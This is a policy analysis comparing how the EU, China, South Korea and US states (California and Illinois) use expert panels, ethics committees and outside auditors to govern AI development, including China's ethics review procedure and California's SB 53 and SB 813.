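A majority vote is a demanding condition for a warning, since 30 of the 60 experts could believe that a model was dangerous and still be unable to issue an alert. A lower threshold would have been more suitable, because an alert only obliges officials to consider the matter. The Commission justifies the majority requirement on the grounds that an alert may have serious implications for the provider, which is fair if an alert damages a company's reputation. Confidentiality makes a majority harder to reach.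 Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see documents that the AI Office obtains for the panel, so the others may have to vote on their colleagues' account of the evidence. Under the regulation, experts are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid.

No qualified alert was on public record as of late November 2026, and the Commission's report on the 23 November meeting does not mention one. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because the regulation's list of documents for publication covers the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not name alerts. The panel may have had little reason to issue one that autumn, since the AI Office can investigate without an alert and had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert would matter more if the office had overlooked a risk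 or preferred not to act on it.

### The advisory forum

The forum represents the groups that the Act affects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and cybersecurity, and the three European standards organisations. The other members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and serve for two years (*The Advisory Forum*; FRA, 2026).

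Under Article 67, the forum may prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the member states' board. Its firmest legal right is that the Commission must consult it before asking standards bodies to write a standard under the Act, and when drafting "common specifications", the rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The Commission does not have to follow the advice.

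The forum started too late to influence several important decisions. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. Civil society groups and researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) that the AI Office had not told them enough about the timetable. The Commission later appointed the forum and the scientific panel on the same day, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then officials had worked without the forum's advice on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI and on the Omnibus, a law amending the Act, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. ECNL, an advocacy group for civil society organisations, had helped to organise the letter.

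ECNL also counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. That is probably a larger share than civil society had in drafting the Code of Practice, though the comparison is rough because trade associations can also be non-profits. The forum's leadership is more evenly divided. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one for non-commercial interests, from the digital rights group CDT Europe, and one for commercial interests, from the Portuguese software company Starkdata. At the same meeting it adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office may want its advice. The Commission's account mentions no formal opinion.

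### The ethics group and the joint statement of November 2026

The European Group on Ethics descends from a committee on biotechnology that the Commission set up in 1991. Under the mandate the Commission renewed in 2021, it has up to 15 members from fields including law, philosophy and the natural and social sciences. It works at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. In September 2026 it called for an anticipatory approach to the combination of AI and neurotechnology, according to community.era.gv.at's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). Its other advice that year concerned the green transition and the value of nature.

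On 16 November 2026 the group issued a statement on AI with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small panel of scientists who also advise the Commission. The abstract, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, makes four main recommendations:

- The EU should not compromise its existing legislation. It should enforce the AI Act effectively and keep regulation in step with the technology.
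- Low-risk applications may advance faster, but systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
- Europe should build its own capacity to evaluate AI, independent of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.
- Monitoring, independent evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation should continue to improve, and institutions should learn from near-misses as well as failures.

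The call to protect existing law came after the Omnibus had already postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The advice on near-misses addresses a specific problem, because the Code of Practice's chairs had weakened a provision on reporting them. The third recommendation would cost the most, but the AI Office's shortage of staff is a reason to adopt it.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission published a news item about the statement, calling joint advice from the two groups an unusual step. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies lists earlier joint advice with the scientific advisers, on pandemics in 2020. The Commission had not publicly replied to the recommendations by late November, less than two weeks after publication.

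DG Humana, an American non-profit, objects that a promise to protect "human agency" leaves open whose agency. The group imagines a housing clerk who oversees an AI tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has forty minutes to check two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. Ethics advice can call for "human oversight" without specifying who must do what, but a law has to specify this.

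### How the guidelines of 2019 reached the Act

The work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018, is the best test of whether European ethics advice can become law. The European Group on Ethics had laid the groundwork that March by proposing principles for AI. In April 2019 the expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements and a list of questions for checking whether a system meets them. More than 350 organisations tested the list.

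The Commission drew on the results in a 2020 policy paper. The Commission found that existing law already covered several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically dealt with transparency, traceability and human oversight. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said it had used the guidelines to derive the minimum requirements for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

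| Requirement of 2019 | Duty in the AI Act | What the Act omits or leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14); deployers assign competent staff (Article 26) | A general duty to support users' own decisions |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reproducible results |
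| Privacy and data governance | Checks on the quality of data (Article 10) | Privacy, which remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); notice to people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | A full account of how a system reached its output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) | Diverse design teams and consultation with affected people (voluntary, Article 95) |
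| Societal and environmental well-being | Providers of general-purpose models record energy use (Annex XI) | Reducing environmental harm (voluntary, Article 95) |
| Accountability | Logs and quality management (Articles 12 and 17) | Outside audit in most cases, since most providers may assess their own systems |

Technical requirements that an engineer can document were the most likely to become binding, while social and environmental aims were mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed an article that would have asked everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, close to the expert group's own. The final Act omits this article and mentions the group's seven principles only in Recital 27, which describes them as non-binding.

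The guidelines had less influence on the rules for frontier models. Most of the duties in the table fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Legislators added most of the duties for general-purpose models in negotiations after ChatGPT appeared.

The legislators were stricter on social scoring than their advisers had first been. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In 2019 he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had reduced them to "critical concerns" under pressure from its industry members, and he called the result ethics washing. One of these concerns was the scoring of citizens. Two months later the group recommended banning mass scoring, and Article 5 of the Act now prohibits social scoring. Autonomous weapons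 were another concern, but the Act excludes military AI.

It is hard to say how much the guidelines influenced the AI Act. EU product safety law already used risk assessment and technical documentation, so the Commission might have written similar duties anyway. Ursula von der Leyen had also promised AI legislation when she sought the Commission presidency in 2019, which gave officials a reason to look for a ready-made list of requirements. No comparable bill is being prepared that could draw on the ethics group's joint statement.

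### Where the Act requires no review of individual projects

None of these advisers examines a project before it starts, and the Act does not require anyone to get a committee's permission before training a model. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This protects academic freedom, but it also means that a university could build a powerful model for research without any duties under the Act. A company that sells its model cannot rely on this exclusion. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, although according to the Commission's guidelines, providers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks during development too.

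Ethics review of research therefore depends on other rules. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, must submit an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. The Commission can send difficult cases to ethics experts and reject a project that is ethically unacceptable. Like the American review boards, this system does not cover a frontier developer that pays for its own model training.

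The Act comes closest to ethics review in Article 60, on testing certain high-risk systems in real conditions before sale. The provider must generally obtain the informed consent of the people involved and must submit a plan to a national authority, which can refuse it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may usually go ahead. This procedure protects test subjects and does not cover the training of general-purpose models.

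Article 27 requires only some of the organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. In autumn 2026 the European Commission was still collecting comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments.

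Deployers are well placed to make this assessment because a housing office, for example, knows its applicants, while a model developer does not. But the office can see little of how the underlying model works and cannot retrain it, and Article 27 does not require an equivalent assessment from the developer. The deployer also assesses itself. It must send the results to a national authority, but it can use the system without waiting for approval.

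## How do China and South Korea write ethics committees into law?

China requires organisations to get an ethics committee's approval for AI research and development that may pose ethical risks. The EU AI Act has no such requirement. For three kinds of project, the Chinese government also convenes outside experts to re-examine the committee's decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows companies and research institutions to set up ethics committees but does not require them to.

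### Where the Chinese duty comes from

China tightened ethics review after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Official investigators found that he had forged his ethics approval. In March 2022 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government published a policy on research ethics, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The policy told organisations doing sensitive research in fields such as medicine and AI to set up ethics committees. It also called for a list of high-risk research for which outside experts would check the committees' decisions.

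Ten bodies led by China's science ministry turned the policy into an ethics review procedure, which has applied to all fields of science since 1 December 2023. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists seven kinds of research that need expert re-examination. Four concern biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI.

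In 2026 ten departments led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adapted this procedure to AI. Sources give three dates for the resulting AI Measures. The departments signed the notice on 20 March and released it on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. The state news agency Xinhua reported the ministry's announcement a day later in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Measures took effect on the day of issue, so they appear to have been in force for almost two weeks before the public could read them.

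Both sets of Measures are ministerial rules, which rank below statutes. They are based on the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which since its 2021 revision has made research institutions and companies responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own work.

Article 9 of China's new AI ethics rules refers back to the 2023 Measures, which require an organisation to have a committee only if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation, describes the duty more broadly, as covering all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI. An organisation without a committee must still have any project within the scope of the Measures reviewed, and can commission a service centre to do this. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres, which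 also offer training and advice.

The scope is broad, covering AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. However, the organisation first judges for itself whether a project poses such a risk, and if it sees none, it sends nothing to the committee, even if its judgment is wrong.

### From application to decision

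The project head applies to the committee with a description of the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. The application must also include an assessment of the ethical risks and plans for monitoring them and responding to emergencies. The committee decides whether to accept the application and whether to use the general, simplified or emergency procedure.

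Under the general procedure, at least five members must attend a meeting. They must include people with different kinds of expertise, in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee may invite outside advisers, who cannot vote. Members consider six criteria:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the developer has taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation".
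- **Control:** whether the system can cope with unusual conditions, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
- **Transparency:** whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and has tried to make its output explainable.
- **Accountability:** whether logs allow people to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
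- **Privacy:** whether the developer adequately protects personal data.

A Chinese committee can therefore consider harm to society at large, which American institutional review boards are told not to consider. But the criteria are broad and set no test result or level of risk at which a committee must refuse approval, so two committees could follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions on the same model.

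The committee has 30 days from acceptance to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases. The Chinese text requires a fresh review after changes, so a developer cannot make them and proceed, although Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification". The 2023 Measures, which fill gaps in the AI Measures, require two-thirds of the members present to support a decision. At a meeting of five, approval needs four votes, so two members can block it.

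A developer that disagrees with an ethics committee's decision has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days.

After approving a project, the committee must normally check it again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or stop the work if the risks have changed. This suits AI development better than a single decision at the start, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

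Low-risk projects, small changes and routine follow-ups can go through the simplified procedure, in which two members may be enough. If either has doubts or they disagree, the case moves to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-examination, the committee has 36 hours for its own review. The 2023 Measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

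### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI development need expert re-examination after a committee or service centre has passed them:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

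State-owned companies under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, while most other organisations apply to their province. The authority convenes at least five leading specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee may not take part. The panel either approves or disapproves, and two-thirds of all the experts must support its opinion. The authority must send the result within 30 days of receiving the application.

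The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion, but in practice the panel has a veto, because the 2023 Measures make it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed re-examination. After approval, the committee must normally follow up at least every six months.

The panel examines whether the first decision was lawful and reasonable. It works mainly from documents, though it can ask the developer and the committee for explanations. The Measures do not expressly give it the right to test a model. The panel must also consider China's technological development needs, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

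The list has no threshold for computing power and was not designed around the catastrophic risks in American state laws. A general-purpose chatbot could fall under the heading of public opinion because it can write persuasive political text, and an AI agent that controls industrial equipment could count as a highly autonomous system. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not need re-examination for that reason alone. The departments could close this gap by adding to the list, which does not require rewriting the Measures.

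### The waiver in Article 26

Article 26 can waive expert re-examination for projects already subject to registration, filing or official approval in areas such as generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters media). The other procedure must include ethical compliance among its conditions or the matters it regulates. Explaining the Measures in *China Electronics News* (2026), the ministry described the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

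Skipping a second official review of the same question makes sense if both reviews are equally thorough and happen at the same time. The timing may differ, because ethics review should come before development, while Chinese rules on generative AI mainly apply when a company offers a service to the public. If the later procedure replaces re-examination, no outside expert may see the project until the developer has trained the model. A refusal would then cost the company more, and officials would find it harder to insist on one.

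The waiver may also apply most often to the most influential systems. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people must complete the filing procedure, which might excuse it from re-examination, while a university building a similar model only for research would have no filing to rely on. The Measures do not specify how thoroughly the other procedure must examine ethics.

No clause of the AI Measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the authorities, although Geopolitechs also claims that they must. Article 26 links the two procedures the other way round, since filing may make re-examination unnecessary. The claim may come from separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, which require providers to have a system for ethics review, but having such a system does not prove that a committee approved a particular model.

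### How a developer would go through the steps

A hypothetical private company wants to build a model that writes political commentary and adapts it to each reader. It has its own ethics committee, and no other approval procedure applies.

1. The project head submits the plan and risk assessment. The committee accepts the application on 1 September and recognises that the model could influence public opinion, which puts it on the re-examination list.
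2. The committee meets on 25 September. Its members worry that customers could use the model to imitate grassroots support for a policy, and they ask for limits on automated posting and a plan for detecting abuse.
3. The company revises the project, and the committee passes it on 20 October. This is only a preliminary approval, so development cannot begin.
4. The company applies to the province on 22 October. The province convenes a panel, which has to report by 21 November.
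5. The panel approves, and the committee makes its final decision on 25 November. The company must register the project on a national platform within 30 days.
6. The committee checks the project again by 25 May. If the model has become much more persuasive than the company expected, the committee must reassess it, and a major change in risk requires another expert re-examination.

The process takes 85 days in this example, and the revision and second review account for most of them. That is a serious delay for a company whose competitors release models every few months. The process also gives people outside the project two chances to stop it before development, which neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws provide.

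The example also shows a problem with using public opinion as a criterion. An independent expert might worry that the model would manipulate readers, while an official might worry that readers would use it to criticise the government. The Measures do not distinguish between protecting people from manipulation and protecting the state from criticism, so the power to refuse can be used for either. According to CSET's summary, the 2025 draft aims to prevent danger to human life and to stop technology from undermining the "Communist Party-led social order".

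### What changed after the consultation

China's industry ministry published a draft for comment in August 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the government sought extensive input from companies, universities and research institutes while preparing it, a list that does not include civil society groups. Chinese social organisations have to register with the government and work under official oversight, so even if they had taken part, their role would not have been equivalent to that of independent groups in Europe.

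CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft, and comparing it with the final text shows the main differences.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations that have the means to set one up | Organisations that the 2023 Measures require to have one |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from expected use |
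| Main review criteria | No separate heading for privacy | Separate headings for privacy and human well-being |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | May not do both for the same project |
| Laws named as a basis for penalties | The science law | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
| Re-examination list, main deadlines and waiver | Three kinds of activity; 30 days for each review; waiver available | No change in substance |

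Several changes strengthened the rules. The restriction on service centres prevents a centre from re-examining its own decision. The new heading on privacy gives committees a clearer reason to ask about personal data, although the 2023 Measures already covered the subject.

The final text weakens the risk assessment by no longer requiring applicants to cover misuse and abuse. Many of the worst risks from a frontier model come from people using it in ways its developer did not intend. A committee can still ask about these risks, because the criteria include the balance of risks and benefits. The final text also no longer calls for records good enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong, although it still requires each stage to be traceable.

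It is not possible to tell which of these changes came from public comments. In *China Electronics News*, the ministry explained the purpose and operation of the Measures but did not describe the comments or explain the revisions. The departments may have changed the text after talking among themselves. The departments involved also changed. The culture ministry and the financial regulator helped draft the Measures but did not sign the final version, while the education ministry joined. By contrast, the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice gave reasons for some of their decisions.

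### Can a company's own committee be independent?

In China, an organisation sets up the ethics committee that reviews its own projects and provides the committee's staff, office and money. It must also take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently. If a member refuses a valuable project, it may be the work of her own managers.

The 2023 Measures contain some protections. A committee needs at least seven members, including people from other organisations, and members with a conflict of interest must withdraw. Obstructing a review or forging an approval is a violation. The organisation must also register the committee and report on its work each year, so officials can check whether it exists and what it has done.

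These protections have gaps. The AI Measures require different kinds of expertise at a meeting but do not expressly require the outsiders to attend, so five employees could apparently hold a valid meeting on their own. Neither set of Measures requires a committee to publish its decisions, so unless someone complains, the public may never learn that a committee approved a dangerous project or that managers pressured it to do so. Organisations are also primarily responsible for investigating their own ethics violations, although a higher authority takes over when the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion.

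Expert re-examination is the strongest protection because the experts come from outside the committee. But it covers only the listed projects, and a province that wants to attract AI companies may not choose the strictest experts. Service centres also provide some independence, since their staff do not work for the developer. But a centre that relies on commissions has a reason to keep its customers satisfied, and the Measures do not specify how centres should earn their money.

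Penalties may be too weak to make a well-funded company comply. The AI Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. The 2022 policy listed sanctions such as stopping the research, recovering public funds and barring people from government-funded projects. An order to stop would hurt any developer, but the financial sanctions matter less to a company that pays for its own research. China's personal information law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of annual turnover, but a company that skipped the review would face them only if it had also broken that law.

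### Evidence from the pilot cities

The ministry began a pilot of the AI Measures on 1 June 2026 and planned to run it until 30 November. Each participating province was to nominate one or two cities, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot takes place in provinces that already have national zones for AI innovation. The pilot's results may therefore not apply to places with fewer specialists.

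The pilot asks provinces to write detailed rules and cities to help set up committees and service centres. Officials also plan to develop more than five standards and a database of ethics cases, which could help committees treat similar projects alike. Provincial authorities must conduct at least three expert re-examinations during the six months. The ministry's low target suggests that these reviews are not yet common.

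The Measures already gave companies and research institutions in China a basic duty to carry out ethics reviews. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as imposing this requirement, but the pilot is better understood as an attempt to build the committees, standards and expertise needed to fulfil it.

On 26 August the ministry said it was organising ethics reviews and related services in several cities (*Beijing News*, 2026), but this does not show how many projects the committees refused or changed. No evaluation of the pilot was public by late November. Cities that perform well can receive publicity, funding and favourable policies, which gives them a reason to describe the results positively. A useful evaluation would count refusals and required changes as well as completed reviews, and check whether developers complied.

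Liu Junrong, who studies medical ethics at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the quality of ethics review in medicine varies between institutions. He wants committees to include people who understand the technology they review, or at least to hire independent advisers. He also warns that researchers must follow the approved plan in practice, not only on paper. Medical institutions have had longer than AI companies to build their committees, so the shortage of competent reviewers is probably worse in AI.

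### South Korea's optional committees

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Under Article 27, the government may publish ethics principles on matters such as safety, access to AI products and AI's contribution to people's lives. The science minister must make plans to put them into practice. The country had had voluntary ethics standards since 2020, and the Act added a basis in statute. The Act sets no penalty for companies that break the principles.

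Article 28 allows AI companies, universities and research institutes to set up "private autonomous" ethics committees. A committee can check whether the institution follows the principles, investigate risks to safety and human rights, supervise research and train staff. The institution decides how the committee works, but the members cannot all be of the same sex, and they must include someone able to judge social and ethical questions and someone from outside the institution. The minister may publish model guidelines to help committees remain fair and neutral.

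Under South Korea's Act, an institution can choose not to have an AI ethics committee, or can set one up without the power to stop a project. The legislature could have made the committees compulsory, as the country's bioethics law already does with review boards at many institutions that conduct research on human subjects. The Act also has no equivalent of China's expert re-examination.

South Korea also has a national AI committee under the president, now called the National AI Strategy Committee. Its ministers and outside experts decide national plans and can make recommendations on AI ethics to public bodies, but they do not approve individual projects.

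Local governments can also set up their own committees. Seocho, a district of Seoul, has set up a committee of 15 experts in technology, ethics and education under a local ordinance, according to Herald Business' *Seocho-gu Launches AI Committee to Deliver Safe, Trustworthy Public Administration*. It will advise on the ethics, safety and reliability of AI services that the district uses, and the district plans to extend the committee's advice to private companies. Although the committee's role is only advisory, it is more closely tied to actual decisions than a national set of principles is, because the district can follow its advice before buying or launching a service.

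### Criticism of the Korean Act

Korean civil society groups have focused on people affected by AI systems they did not choose to use. After the Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other groups argued that it did little to protect citizens. They objected that the "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and public bodies, while a patient or loan applicant may have no comparable protection. They also criticised the Act for having no list of prohibited uses.

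South Korea's optional ethics committees do little to ensure that companies hear from the people their products affect. Article 28 requires a committee to include an outsider, but the company can choose an academic or lawyer with no connection to those people. A bank could set up a committee that follows every membership rule without hearing from anyone who has been refused a loan. China's rules also emphasise professional expertise and reserve no place for affected people.

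ITIF, by contrast, objects to the Act's reliance on self-assessment and paperwork and favours measurable results. That objection would also count against compulsory committees that mainly read plans. Such a committee can ask whether a company intends to monitor its model, but testing the model can show whether it gives dangerous instructions. Even with tests, someone has to decide whether a system for ranking job applicants is fair enough to use, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgment.

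The science ministry has defended the Act as a way to give companies legal certainty and build a safe domestic industry, and has promised guidelines to clarify the rules. It has also said it will not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect in January 2026. After that grace period, companies can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failures such as not telling people that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI or disobeying an official order to correct a violation, but not for having no ethics committee.

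The grace period gives small companies time to learn what the law requires, but it also delays evidence about whether the Act works. The ministry has used the time to bring industry, academia and civil society into a forum on reviewing the Act. The forum could recommend requiring some developers to set up a committee, but the legislature would have to change Article 28.

### Compulsory and optional committees

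A compulsory committee requirement covers companies that would rather avoid scrutiny. Optional committees are likely to appear first in companies that already take ethics seriously or want to reassure their customers, while a reckless developer can go without one. China's system only partly solves this problem, because the developer first decides whether its project poses an ethical risk. But a Chinese company that wrongly leaves a project out of review can face an investigation, whereas a Korean company breaks no rule by not creating a committee.

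Chinese and Korean committees differ most when members object to a project. If a Chinese committee refuses a project, the developer cannot lawfully continue without approval. If a Korean committee objects, the company's own rules determine whether the project must stop. The directors could give the committee a binding veto, but Article 28 does not prevent them from removing it when it becomes expensive.

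Requiring committees by law also has drawbacks. Every organisation that needs one must find people who understand AI, ethics and law, and many may appoint whoever is available. Members can then spend their time on forms for harmless projects. An optional committee may attract more committed people and adapt its work to the company's risks. Service centres and simplified reviews reduce the burden in China, but small developers may still struggle to describe their projects in the detail the application requires.

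South Korea could require committees only for developers of the most capable models and for companies whose systems make important decisions about people. This would limit the cost while still covering the projects where a committee's refusal matters most. The law could also make members more independent than their Chinese counterparts by letting an outside body appoint some of them and requiring the company to publish its reasons whenever it goes ahead against their advice.

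## How have US states joined statute to expert panels and outside auditors?

California and Illinois require large AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and both states have turned to outside auditors as a check. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. California has so far decided only how it will recognise qualified assessors, and developers do not have to hire one. No American state requires AI developers to submit their projects to an ethics committee.

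### The veto of SB 1047

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly audit by an outside firm.

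Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

The argument about size does not fully explain the veto. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and places its heavier duties only on companies with high revenue. The two bills differ more in what they require. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer should not have released its model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose their own safety rules and follow them.

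### What the expert group recommended and what became law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to help the state develop a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took public comments until 8 April and issued the final version on 17 June. It did not endorse any bill.

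In its comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cited research arguing that evaluators cannot audit a model rigorously if they see only its answers, and that they also need information about its training and deployment (CDT, 2025). The final report said that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft. Developers had released more capable models that spring, so the comments were probably not the main reason.

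The table compares the group's main recommendations with SB 53.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model | Information on how people use a model after release, and with what effects |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who work on the most serious safety risks; an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors |
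| Evaluation by third parties | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | A duty to use any |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith | Nothing | The whole recommendation |
| Reporting of harmful events | Developers report the most serious incidents to the state's emergency office | Less serious harms |
| Thresholds that suit the purpose of the rule and keep up with the technology | A computing threshold, a revenue test and yearly advice on updates | A test based on a model's actual effects |

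California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework.

The law matches the group's advice most closely on disclosure. Legislators could accept that advice most easily while they were unsure how serious the danger was. A California State Assembly analysis described the risks of frontier models as currently "speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic.

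An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee lists several other California bills that lost an audit requirement as they moved through the legislature. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded from this that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who may conduct audits and by what standards.

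The shortage of auditors was a weak reason to abandon audits altogether, because few firms will train AI auditors until someone is required to hire them. A legislature can give firms time to train them by passing the requirement well before it takes effect, as Illinois did.

### How SB 813 works

Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization".

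The Government Operations Agency, part of the state executive, makes the designations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency has still to write the criteria for choosing among applicants. In doing so it must at least consider whether an organisation:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them;
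- has people with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the control of the company it assesses, and does not depend on that company for its operations or management.

The company may pay market rates for its assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for reasons such as false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

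A verification organisation assesses the risks that an AI system or model poses. It does not have to check whether the developer obeys state law, although CIO Dive describes such checks as the bill's purpose. The definition of AI is broad, so an organisation could assess a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a frontier model. The state will identify standards but does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

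SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before developing or selling AI. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an auditor examined it under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but the injured person might obtain the auditor's criticisms, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against commissioning an audit.

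The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. There is no deadline for the first designation. A designated organisation must report to the agency and the Legislature each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. These reports cover its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, but they need not include its findings about any company's models.

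### What the Legislature took out of SB 813

An early version of the bill gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and revoked certification from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

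A later version dropped this protection and transferred the designations to a new state commission. The commission was to have seven members by June 2026: two from AI businesses, and one each from academia, civil society, labour, the state's accountancy board and the attorney general's office. It would have set minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements.

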